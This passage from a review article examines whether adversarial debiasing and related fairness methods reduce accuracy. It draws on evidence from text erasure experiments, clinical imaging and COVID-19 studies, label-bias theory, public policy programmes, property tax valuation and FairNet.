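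On the biographies, RLACE lost 1.1 points of accuracy, while INLP and LEACE lost 0.2 and left about the same gap. On the tweets, KCE lost 0.9 points and SUP lost 0.3, again with nearly equal gaps. These results suggest that the adversarial methods, RLACE and KCE, lose slightly more accuracy than the others, though differences this small could be due to chance. The excess is also well below the losses in the encoder experiments. On photographs from CelebA, the adversarial methods did not reduce accuracy. With a pretrained image model, RLACE and KCE were both 91.8% accurate, compared with 91.1% for the untreated model and 85.7% for INLP. However, INLP roughly halved the gap between men and women, which RLACE and KCE did not.

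Most of the gaps in the table barely changed, and INLP and LEACE widened the gap on the tweets. This may be partly because Mogharabin and colleagues chose every method's settings by validation performance rather than fairness, which favours mild erasure. A gap can also narrow because the classifier performs worse for every group. RLACE reduced the gap on the biographies by 1.4 points, but the worst-off group's F1 score fell by 1.6. On the tweets, all five older erasure methods lowered that score. Only KINDER clearly raised it on both datasets.

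KINDER's higher accuracy on the biographies could come from the new nonlinear features it gives the final layer, which could improve a classifier even if nothing were deleted from them. Testing a version that computes the cosines but deletes nothing would separate this effect from that of erasure.

Measured accuracy also depends on the layer that turns the cleaned representation into a prediction. On tabular hospital records from the MIMIC-IV dataset, the untreated network was 91.9% accurate. With the original prediction layers replaced by a linear one, INLP, RLACE, LEACE and KCE reached 78% to 80%, and KINDER 80.6%. When Mogharabin and colleagues trained KINDER together with the network's own prediction layers, accuracy was 92.0%. Most of KINDER's apparent eleven-point loss therefore came from the replacement layer and the lack of joint training, not from removing the attribute. With the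 linear layer, F1, which is more sensitive to the rarer label, rose from 39.9 to at least 42.6 for every eraser except KCE. The replacement may also explain much of the older erasers' twelve-point drop in accuracy, but the main comparison does not include them with the original layers.

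## Evidence from clinical data and new hospitals

Few people would defend using gender to predict someone's income or profession, but in medicine sex and age often affect which diseases a patient is likely to have, and ancestry sometimes does too, so base rates can differ between groups for real reasons. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) report in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* that 0.6% of inpatients aged 30 to 44 at Stanford's hospitals died during their stay, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. A risk score with the same average in both age groups would misstate the average risk for at least one of them.

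Medical models are often used in hospitals that did not supply their training data. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026) cites a review of 83 radiology studies. Of the models tested on outside data, almost half lost at least a moderate amount of accuracy and nearly a quarter lost a lot. One model for detecting pneumonia had relied partly on image features specific to a hospital. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a correlation that holds in the training data but has no clinical basis. Signs of a patient's race or age could also act as shortcuts, in which case removing them might improve a model's accuracy in a new hospital.

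### Accuracy overall and within each group

Pfohl and colleagues trained neural networks on health records, using a penalty for differences between the groups' predictions instead of an adversary. Their results therefore show how much enforcing fairness can reduce performance without the instability of adversarial training. The records came from Stanford (198,644 patients), a US insurance database (about 8 million) and intensive care units in Boston (26,170). The networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. The sensitive attributes were age, sex, and race and ethnicity. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, the researchers tried six penalties at ten weights. Each penalty used either MMD or the difference in average predictions to target demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity.

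With few exceptions, the penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity worsened performance within every group, and larger weights worsened it more. The parity penalties had mixed effects. Some changed performance little, and a few improved it for one group. For readmission at Stanford, AUC among Black patients rose from 66% to 69%. But only about 450 Black patients in the dataset were readmitted, and the test set was a tenth of the data, so this gain was measured on about 45 readmissions and could be due to chance.

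Some of these losses may have been avoidable. Pfohl and colleagues note that a penalty could exaggerate the trade-off compared with methods that impose fairness as a constraint. They also trained the debiased networks with the general settings that had worked best for the plain network.

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compares a plain network with ten other methods on ten collections of medical images, including X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. Three of the methods are adversarial: LAFTR, by Madras and colleagues; CFair, the conditional method of Zhao, Coston and colleagues; and Learning Not to Learn (LNL), which minimizes the information about the attribute in the representation. Across 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, no method was significantly better than the plain network on overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-off group or the gap between the groups' AUCs.

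The smallest datasets are of little use for estimating a loss of accuracy. With age as the attribute, LAFTR's AUC was 13 points above the plain network's on a set of 420 retinal photographs and 10 points below it on a set of about 300 lung scans. The two chest X-ray collections, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston, are more informative because together they contain almost 600,000 images. The table gives results with race (white or non-white) as the attribute, averaged over the two collections. For the last two columns, the researchers trained each network on one collection and tested it on the other.

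| Method | AUC, same hospital | Worse-off group | AUC, other hospital | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.1% | 86.7% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| LAFTR | 87.2% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| CFair | 87.0% | 86.6% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| LNL | 85.8% | 85.4% | 83.2% | 82.7% |

At the same hospital, LAFTR and CFair matched the plain network. LNL lost over a point of AUC, and the worse-off group lost as much as everyone else. The methods had little bias to remove, because the plain network's AUCs for the two racial groups were already within a point of each other. For each method, Zong and colleagues also selected the network with the best AUC for the worst-off group, which tends to favour mild debiasing.

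(The same rule helped the plain network. Choosing its settings by the worst-off group's AUC instead of the overall AUC significantly improved results for that group, with no significant loss overall.)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, report a more favourable result for adversaries. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, using six methods. The four tasks were to recognize an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or an X-ray with no abnormal finding. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. The methods included the domain-adversarial network (DANN) of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues and a version of it that takes the label into account.

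They measured bias by missed diagnoses, meaning sick patients whom the network classified as healthy. For an enlarged heart, the plain networks' miss rates differed by about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC, and so could GroupDRO, which has no adversary and trains for the group with the highest loss. The AUC of the worst-off group also stayed similar. Results were similar for other diseases and attributes, and for photographs of skin and eyes, although the skin models had gaps of less than two points before debiasing.

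The two studies' results may be compatible. A network that scores all young patients too low will miss many of their illnesses at a shared threshold, but it may still rank young patients correctly among themselves. Raising their scores closes the gap in missed diagnoses without changing the AUC of either age group. The main comparison by Zong and colleagues used AUC, so it could not detect this kind of improvement.

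### Calibration

Shifting one group's scores can also make them less accurate as probabilities. Suppose a score satisfies equalized odds at every threshold, and a particular value of it is ten times as common among patients who die as among those who survive. Equalized odds requires this ratio to be the same in both groups. For the two Stanford age groups, the probability of death at that score follows from the base rates:

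$$\frac{10 \times 0.006}{10 \times 0.006 + 0.994} \approx 6\% \qquad\qquad \frac{10 \times 0.04}{10 \times 0.04 + 0.96} \approx 29\%$$

The first figure is for patients aged 30 to 44 and the second for those aged 75 to 89. No single probability is right for both. A doctor who treated everyone above a stated risk of 15% would either overtreat the younger patients with this score or undertreat the older ones.

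Two of the studies above found this kind of damage. In the study by Pfohl and colleagues, networks trained without fairness penalties were well calibrated in each group. Penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity generally worsened calibration within the groups, while parity penalties often affected it less. Some penalties also made the same score correspond to different risks in different groups, and where this effect was large, it mainly affected a few groups.

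When Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to recognize X-rays with no abnormal finding, the networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. The networks with smaller error-rate gaps also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision (precision averaged over thresholds).

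### What happened at other hospitals

In the chest X-ray table, every method, including those that hide race, lost about three to four points of AUC when tested on data from the other hospital. LAFTR still matched the plain network, while CFair and LNL scored about a point lower, both overall and for the worse-off group.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested their Boston networks on five other collections, from Stanford, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The most accurate networks in Boston were generally also the most accurate elsewhere, but the ranking by fairness was much less stable. For fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, the correlation between the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute,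 five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5. Networks on the Pareto front in Boston were often not on it in the other collections.

Part of the reason is that moving a model to a new hospital can affect one group more than another. A plain network trained at Stanford to recognize healthy X-rays had almost no gap between men and women there. In Boston, the share of sick patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men, which left a gap of about three points. Debiasing at Stanford could hardly have prevented this, since there was almost no gap to correct.

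The same study provides the best evidence in favour of adversarial removal. The researchers took the networks whose AUC was close to the best plain network's and compared rules for choosing among them, judging each rule by the gap in missed diagnoses at outside sites. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, choosing the network with the least leakage gave a smaller gap on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. When they picked the network that was fairest in Boston from each training method, DANN's had the smallest average gap at the outside sites.

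However, the reported significance is far too strong. The p-value for DANN against the plain method is about $10^{-117}$, which a rank test on 42 pairs of results cannot produce. The researchers probably applied the test to their 1,000 bootstrap resamples (repeated random draws from the same results). More resamples would make the p-value smaller without adding evidence. The 42 combinations also share training data and test patients, so they aren't independent. DANN's advantage may well be real, but it needs to be tested with other training hospitals.

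Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, worked with blood tests and vital signs instead of images. Their network predicted whether patients arriving at English emergency departments had COVID-19. The training data from Oxford included 114,957 patients from before the pandemic and 701 confirmed cases from its first wave. An output-level adversary for equalized odds tried to predict the patient's ethnicity. The researchers then tested the network on later patients in Oxford and on patients from three other hospital groups. In the table, spread means the standard deviation of a rate across ethnic groups, in percentage points, first without the adversary and then with it:

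| Test patients | Number | Change in AUC | Spread of true positive rates | Spread of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 22,857 | +0.1 points | 3.9 → 2.2 | 5.7 → 5.4 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | −1.0 | 4.9 → 4.8 | 3.6 → 3.6 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | −0.3 | 9.9 → 9.8 | 5.1 → 3.9 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 0 | 9.6 → 9.5 | 10.4 → 9.7 |

The paper concludes that the adversary improved fairness with little or no loss of performance. The loss was small everywhere, but most of the improvement in true positive rates occurred in Oxford. At each of the other three hospital groups, the spread in these rates fell by only a tenth of a point. Portsmouth had the largest loss of AUC and almost no gain in fairness. False positive rates became noticeably more equal in Birmingham and slightly more equal in Bedfordshire.

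In a second experiment, the adversary was trained to predict the patient's hospital group instead of ethnicity. AUC fell from 90.5% to 90.2%, and the spread of true positive rates across hospital groups fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points. This time the training and test patients came from the same four hospital groups, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would perform in a new group.

### Gains that depend on a few patients

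Some groups in the COVID-19 data were also very small. The Birmingham test set included 41 Chinese patients. If infection was as common among them as among the other patients, about two of them had COVID-19, and with two cases the true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A single patient could therefore change the spread by much more than the adversary did. The standard deviation also doesn't show which groups gained or lost, since it shrinks whether the network detects more cases in the worst-served group or fewer in the best-served one.

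In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) studied 768 women of Pima heritage, a Native American people. They used gradient reversal to hide from the model which of three age groups each woman belonged to. In the main test set, the model detected 78% of diabetic women over 50, up from 56%, while AUC barely changed. There were only nine such women, so this gain amounted to two patients. Among women under 30, the detection rate fell by 6.25 points, which would match one more missed patient out of 16. The gap between the best and worst age groups widened from 10 points to 22.

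The researchers then repeated the experiment on five other random splits of the data. The gap narrowed in three, widened in one and stayed the same in the other. On average it fell from 33 points to 30, but the standard deviation across splits was over 27 points.

The design has two further weaknesses. The comparison model was a logistic regression, so the differences could come from the neural network rather than the adversary. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the adversary weight using the test data. Their tuning results include the neural network without the adversary ($\lambda = 0$), which detected 64.8% of the diabetic women, compared with 63.0% at the chosen weight of 0.2, a difference of one patient among the 54 diabetic women in the test set.

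### When the attribute is medically relevant

*Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* (2026), a study of electrocardiograms, argues that sex and age should influence a diagnosis and that an adversary that removes them also removes real physiological information. Its network takes sex and age as inputs and adjusts its features for each patient, with a penalty that discourages unequal performance. Adversarial debiasing had an F1 score of 81.3%, the lowest of the fairness methods compared. That fits the argument, but adversarial debiasing was again being compared with a new method, and poor tuning could also have caused the low score.

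Yang, Zhang and colleagues accept part of this argument. Sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so a model predicting that risk should rely on sex as much as its true effect warrants. They view race differently in the tasks they studied, because its effect on disease may be indirect, for instance through poverty, and may vary from place to place. A model that has learned the link between race and disease in one city could then be wrong in another. The theorem about effective and harmless debiasing doesn't rule out a gain from removing race in that situation, because it assumes that the new patients resemble the old ones.

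There is some evidence that networks use such shortcuts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured leakage with a logistic regression as the attacker. Networks that leaked more tended to have larger gaps in missed diagnoses. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognizing healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations don't prove that the networks used the attribute, since some other difference between the networks could affect both leakage and fairness.

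Jones and Glocker describe an experiment that comes closer to showing the mechanism. The researchers relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained networks on these labels and tested them on the correct ones. They did this for 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, and measured how well a classifier could recognize the group from the images. The classifier's AUC ranged from 64% for sex in retinal photographs to 99% for sex in chest X-rays. Where this AUC was below 90%, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. The mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy where the groups were easier to tell apart. A network that can recognize the group can learn a separate, wrong rule for it, while one that can't must apply the same rule to everybody and benefits from the other group's correct labels. Hiding the attribute might therefore protect patients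 whose illnesses doctors have often missed, although this experiment did not include an adversary.

A network can also contain an attribute without making much use of it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, examined six large pretrained image models on 230,697 Boston X-rays. They removed the part of each representation that linearly predicts an attribute, retrained a linear classifier for ten findings, and measured the drop in AUC:

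| Attribute | How well the representation predicts it (AUC) | Average loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94.2% | under 0.1 points |
| Race (Black or white) | 83% | 0.15 points |
| Heart failure | 77.4% | 1.8 points |

The loss of accuracy depended much more on how strongly an attribute was associated with the findings than on how easily it could be predicted from the representation. Removing information about heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered AUC by 2.6 points but did not narrow the AUC gaps between men and women or between age groups.

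These results challenge the shortcut argument less than they first appear to. The removal was linear, and a nonlinear attacker could still identify sex with an AUC of 97% and race with 91%. Kim and colleagues also measured gaps in AUC, which can stay the same while gaps in missed diagnoses close. Their results do suggest that sex and race can often be removed from such models, at least linearly, with little loss of performance, while age and related illnesses cannot. This may not require an adversary. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that image augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

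### Stored records and systems in use

All the results on adversarial debiasing in this section come from stored records. Yang, Soltan and colleagues call their Oxford test prospective in the sense that the test patients attended hospital later than the training patients, but the network did not influence anyone's care. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also used existing collections, and they advise against using their models in a clinic without careful local testing. The review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) says that one fairness method for chest X-rays still needs prospective testing in the clinical workflow.

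In studies of stored records, an answer also counts as correct only if it matches the recorded label. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports. If radiologists missed a disease more often in one group, a network that detected those missed cases would be marked wrong. Stored records also cannot show whether doctors would follow the network's advice, or whether patients would be healthier if they did.

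Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, a urinary tract infection calculator that is in clinical use but was not adversarially debiased. Its developers revised it to make it fairer across racial groups, and the revised version came closer to equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates across groups. Anderson and colleagues argue that this criterion is not enough, because a missed infection and an unnecessary treatment harm patients in different ways. They therefore built a decision tree that combines the calculator's predictions with the value of each outcome to the patient. This comparison is closer to what matters in a clinic, but it calculates expected benefit rather than measuring patient outcomes in a trial.

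## Studies that find no loss, or a gain

Some researchers argue that the measured trade-off comes largely from unfair labels, which make a fairer model look less accurate, or from poor data about one group. Others have looked for a trade-off in public programmes and found almost none.

A few adversarial networks have lost no accuracy, including the one that hid race in one of the tweet tasks and LAFTR on chest X-rays from another hospital. But most of the evidence against the trade-off comes from other methods, so it is more relevant to the claim that fairness must reduce accuracy than to the claim that adversarial debiasing does.

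### One wrong label among ten people

Suppose five men and five women apply for a job, and three in each group are qualified. A biased manager records one of the qualified women as unqualified. Three classifiers all accept the three qualified men but differ in the women they accept:

| Women accepted | Parity gap | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two with a positive record | 20 points | 100% | 90% |
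| All three qualified women | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| The two with a positive record and one unqualified woman | 0 | 90% | 80% |

Closing the gap seems to lower accuracy by ten points, as measured by the recorded labels. Measured by the correct labels, accuracy rises by ten points if the classifier accepts all the qualified women, but falls by ten points if it closes the gap by accepting an unqualified woman instead. Both classifiers have the same accuracy on the recorded labels.

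The records don't show whether the manager made a mistake, either. If only two of the women were qualified, the data would look the same, and the classifier with the 20-point gap would be perfect.

### Experiments with injected bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, made the same comparison with simulated data. They generated correct labels that were independent of the sensitive attribute and derived biased labels from them. They then trained classifiers on the biased labels and scored them against both sets. They did the same with the COMPAS data, treating recorded reoffending as the correct label and then adding bias. For most of the COMPAS tests, they selected test cases so that the two groups had equal base rates.

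The study compared a plain classifier with three designed to be fair. The first added a fairness penalty on the training data, and the second reweighted the training examples. The third, the study's own method, penalized the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities on additional, unlabelled data.

The fairer classifiers sometimes had lower F1 scores than the plain one on the biased labels, but they had higher scores on the correct labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias. This result depended on the equal base rates. When the COMPAS test data kept their unequal base rates, fairness lowered F1 when label bias was small and raised it only when label bias was large.

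None of these classifiers used an adversary. Madras and colleagues observed that an optimal output-level adversary acts like a fairness penalty, so the argument about labels should also apply to adversarial debiasing. Unstable training could still reduce accuracy.

In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and added selection bias by making positive examples rarer in the protected group, but only in the training data. The two fair classifiers that relied on training data overcompensated by favouring the protected group on the test data, and their accuracy fell even on the correct labels. The method that used unlabelled data stayed close to parity and was more accurate than the plain classifier on both sets of labels. It could do this because the unlabelled data were free of selection bias, an assumption that a NeurIPS reviewer called a critical limitation.

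One reviewer suspected that the paper attacked a straw man, because many researchers already knew that accuracy on biased labels would fall, but later conceded that there might be more confusion about this than they had assumed. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, the reviewers agreed to accept the paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with its execution.

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) re-examined these simulated-bias experiments and argue that results should be expected to differ between selection bias and label bias. In their reading, reweighting corrects selection bias but not label bias, whereas Wick and colleagues had counted it among the methods that failed under selection bias.

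### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that learning from biased data under a fairness constraint can produce the classifier that is most accurate on the correct labels. In their model, the data on the advantaged group are unbiased. In the disadvantaged group, which makes up a share $r$ of the population, some examples are missing, or some positive labels have flipped to negative. The best classifier accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong for a share $\eta$ of each, with its errors spread evenly, so the true base rates are equal.

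Take the case where each positive label in the disadvantaged group flips with probability $\nu$ and nobody is missing. Among classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, the most accurate one is also the best on the correct labels if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\right] > 0$$

Suppose the disadvantaged group is a quarter of the population, the best classifier accepts half of each group and is wrong 10% of the time, and 80% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels have flipped. Of the disadvantaged people whom the best classifier would accept, only 18% still have a positive label. A plain classifier therefore rejects the whole group. Under equal opportunity, it could do that only by rejecting everyone in the larger group with a positive label too, which would cause far more errors. The left side of the condition is 0.44, so the constraint recovers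 the best classifier:

| | Accuracy on biased labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 90% | 80% |
| With equal opportunity | 82% | 90% |

A study that had only the biased labels would report that the fairness constraint lowered accuracy by eight points, even though it raised accuracy measured against the unbiased labels by ten points.

The condition is fairly easy to meet if the disadvantaged group is small. When the group makes up at most a quarter of the population, any $\eta$ below one third meets the condition, however many labels have flipped. If the condition fails, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is the one that rejects everyone.

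Other fairness criteria can rule out the best classifier even when equal opportunity does not. In the example with ten people, the best classifier accepts one of the three women with negative records and neither of the two men with negative records. These unequal rates violate equalized odds as measured on the records, so a method that enforced it would steer away from this classifier.

Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group are missing. The best classifier then accepts a third of the disadvantaged people who remain and half of the other group, which violates parity.

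Flipping labels doesn't change which people are in the data, so in Blum and Stangl's model the best classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups. If flipped labels are the only bias, their claim that parity has similar limitations when labels flip therefore doesn't follow from their model. In the example with 80% flipped labels, parity leads to the same classifier as equal opportunity. This result matters for adversarial debiasing because a standard adversary enforces parity. It also agrees with the simulations of Wick and colleagues, where pushing towards parity helped against label bias.

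The theorem assumes unlimited data and an exact solution to the constrained problem. Blum and Stangl don't consider how to find that solution, and adversarial debiasing might not find it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of classifiers, as long as the most accurate classifier in the class is fair and "robust", meaning that it remains the best under small changes. Whether that classifier is fair still depends on the correct labels, which the user doesn't have.

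### A real dataset with two sets of labels

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, partly addressed the lack of correct labels by using a dataset of 856 students with two labels each: whether the student succeeded at school, and whether people who had seen some of the student's details thought the student would. They trained models on the human guesses and scored the models on both labels. The sensitive attributes were sex and the parents' education.

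Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual outcomes. The methods that seemed to offer the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the outcomes. If that is common, biased labels could distort rankings of debiasing methods as well as estimates of the accuracy loss. But the dataset is very small, and school outcomes can themselves reflect unfair treatment. LAFTR was among the ten methods in the benchmark, but the paper discusses the pattern only for the methods in general.

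The same benchmark contains evidence that biased labels can't explain every loss from an adversary. Defrance and colleagues also trained models to predict who has public health insurance from US census data, which they describe as free of label bias. The plain network's AUC was 81.2%. In one comparison, which limited the parity gap for sex, age and race at once, three methods with a fixed penalty reached between 79.2% and 81.2%, while LAFTR reached 74.6%, so most of LAFTR's loss there looks like excess loss.

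### Less informative data about one group

Accuracy can fall even when every label is correct, if the inputs say less about one group than about the other. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the conflict with equal opportunity to this difference. They measure how well the inputs separate positive from negative cases within a group by the Chernoff information,

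$$C(P_0, P_1) = -\min_{0<u<1} \log \sum_x P_0(x)^{1-u} P_1(x)^u$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of the inputs for negative and positive cases. The larger it is, the lower the error of the best classifier tends to be.

In their example, the input is an exam score, and both labels are equally common. In the privileged group, scores average 0 for negative cases and 4 for positive cases. In the unprivileged group, they average 1 and 4. The standard deviation is always 1. The Chernoff information is 2 for the privileged group and 1.125 for the unprivileged group. The best thresholds lie halfway between the averages, at 2 and 2.5, and miss 2.3% of positive cases in the privileged group and 6.7% in the unprivileged group.

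There are two simple ways to equalize these rates:

- Lowering the unprivileged group's threshold to 2 cuts its missed cases to 2.3%, but its false positive rate rises from 6.7% to 15.9%. Its overall error goes from 6.7% to 9.1%.
- Raising the privileged group's threshold to 2.5 raises that group's error from 2.3% to 3.7% and does nothing for the unprivileged group.

Dutta and colleagues then add a second measurement for the unprivileged group, which averages 1 for negative cases and 2 for positive ones. With both measurements, the group's lowest possible error is 5.7%, and reducing its missed cases to 2.3% raises the error to 7.3%. Equal opportunity therefore adds 1.6 points of error, down from 2.4 with one measurement. They prove that a new input increases the Chernoff information exactly when it provides information about the label that the existing inputs don't.

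They also prove that some "ideal" data distribution always exists on which the fair classifier is the most accurate one. But the ideal distribution isn't unique, and the proof gives no reason to think that the real population matches it. Someone who already believes that the groups would be equally easy to classify under fair conditions can use the result to describe those conditions, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that they would be.

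The argument about data quality is mostly a reason for caution about adversarial debiasing, because an adversary can only remove information from the representation, not add what is missing from the data on one group.

### Benefit programmes with scarce places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) looked for the trade-off in practice in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. Each of their four tasks was to choose a limited number of cases for help or inspection:

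| Task | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California | A small part of 4,500 buildings | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade and others |
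| Help for school projects seeking donations in the US | 1,000 | Poorer schools and others |

They trained ordinary models such as random forests, then gave each group its own threshold so that the programme would reach the same share of those in need in both groups. They set the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period. Before the correction, the better-served group's share was between 50% and 250% higher than the other group's. The correction brought the shares much closer together, and precision (the share of chosen cases that were truly in need) changed by no more than one percentage point in any task. The differences in precision were not statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84), but a test with few time periods could easily miss a small loss, so the size of the change is the better evidence.

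An invented example shows why the loss can be so small. Suppose a programme gives 400 of its 500 places to group 0 and 100 to group 1, and 60% of those chosen from each group are in need, so its precision is 60%. Moving 50 places to group 1 replaces the 50 lowest-ranked people chosen from group 0, who each have a 50% chance of being in need, with the next 50 from group 1, who each have a 45% chance. Overall precision falls by only half a percentage point, to 59.5%. Menon and Williamson describe the same effect, in which changing decisions near the threshold reduces accuracy only slightly.

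But precision in group 1 also falls from 60% to 55%, a larger change than in the average. Whether this is a harm depends on the programme. More people in group 1 receive mental health support they need, and a few more receive support they don't need. The same change would look worse if the programme carried out unwelcome inspections instead. The average precision in the four projects can't rule out such changes within a group.

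Ratios can also make the original unfairness look larger than it was in absolute terms. A programme with few places might reach 9% of the white people in need and 6% of the others. The first share is 50% higher, but moving only a few places would equalize the two shares.

None of the projects used adversarial training. The group-specific thresholds also required knowing each person's group when making the decision, which adversarial methods usually do not require. Still, such thresholds would be a simple baseline for judging how much of the accuracy lost to adversarial debiasing on the same data is avoidable.

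### Property taxes

The largest study in which accuracy and fairness rose together is *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, which covers 26 million home sales in 95% of US counties. Counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value. In the study, estimates count as unfair if owners of cheap homes are taxed on a larger share of the sale price than owners of expensive ones. By one measure, the estimates were unfair in 98% of counties.

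The usual cause is a lack of data. Suppose two homes are worth $100,000 and $300,000, and a model with almost no information about them values both at $200,000. The owner of the cheaper home pays tax on twice its value, while the other owner pays tax on two thirds. A model with more information might estimate $120,000 and $280,000. Its errors are smaller, which also makes the tax fairer.

The researchers trained two models for each of 2,059 counties, one that used three characteristics of each home and one that added up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. The researchers then added census data about neighbourhoods to the counties' existing valuations. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

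Better data therefore rarely caused a conflict between accuracy and fairness, although most counties in both tests had no significant change in both measures. The study also describes a conflict in Cook County, Illinois, where owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal can correct an error, but if mostly wealthy owners appeal, the valuations become more accurate and less fair.

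The study didn't train any model to be fair, with an adversary or otherwise. It shows that the existing valuations were far from the Pareto front, so both measures could improve. The researchers acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where valuations are already close to the front. The fairness measure also concerns home prices rather than group membership, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when an encoder is trained to hide race or gender.

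### FairNet and its baselines

Some recent methods are presented as improving fairness without any loss of accuracy. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) corrects only some of a network's predictions. A small detector estimates from a hidden layer whether an input belongs to the minority group. If the estimate is high enough, the network applies a set of small weight adjustments. Training pulls the adjusted representations of minority examples towards those of majority examples with the same label. The detector works only if the hidden layer contains information about group membership, which adversarial debiasing trains an encoder to remove.

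Let $p$ be the minority's share of the population, and suppose the correction makes the network less accurate for the majority and more accurate for the minority. Overall accuracy doesn't fall if

$$\frac{\text{share of minority corrected}}{\text{share of majority corrected}} \;\ge\; \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{\text{accuracy lost on majority}}{\text{accuracy gained on minority}}$$

If the minority is 10% of the population, and the correction raises its accuracy by five points and lowers the majority's by one, the right side of the condition is 1.8. A detector that flags 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority has a ratio of 4, which exceeds 1.8, so overall accuracy rises, by about 0.2 points. The condition is simple arithmetic and doesn't prove that the correction helps the minority or does little harm to the majority. Zhou and colleagues argue only that both are likely.

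Their results on CelebA photographs and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, include the accuracy for the worst-off group:

| Method | CelebA: accuracy | Worst group | MultiNLI: accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.8% | 77.9% | 82.6% | 67.3% |
| GroupDRO | 94.0% | 87.4% | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| FairNet, some group labels in training | 95.9% | 86.5% | 82.6% | 76.5% |
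| FairNet, all group labels | 95.9% | 88.2% | 82.6% | 78.5% |

The comparison covers FairNet and eight other methods, including the plain network, but no adversarial debiasing. The best version of FairNet receives the true group label of every test example, while GroupDRO doesn't. When FairNet had only some group labels in training and none at test time, it kept its accuracy but helped the worst group slightly less than GroupDRO did.

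The tasks are also unusual tests of fairness. On CelebA, the network predicts whether a person is male, and the sensitive attribute is blond hair. On MultiNLI, the attribute is whether a sentence contains a negation. Race and gender are the sensitive attributes only in an experiment on hate speech, where FairNet lowered a language model's equalized-odds gap from 20.1 to 9.8 points for race and from 12.9 to 8.2 for gender, with accuracy almost unchanged at 79.7%. That experiment compares FairNet only with the plain model.

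When Zhou and colleagues removed the detector and corrected every input, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.1% on CelebA and from 82.6% to 81.0% on MultiNLI, while the worst group did slightly better. This may be the most informative result for adversarial debiasing, because an adversary also changes the representation of every input. Some of the accuracy it loses might therefore come from altering predictions that needed no correction. Testing this would require training an adversary on the same data with and without a detector.
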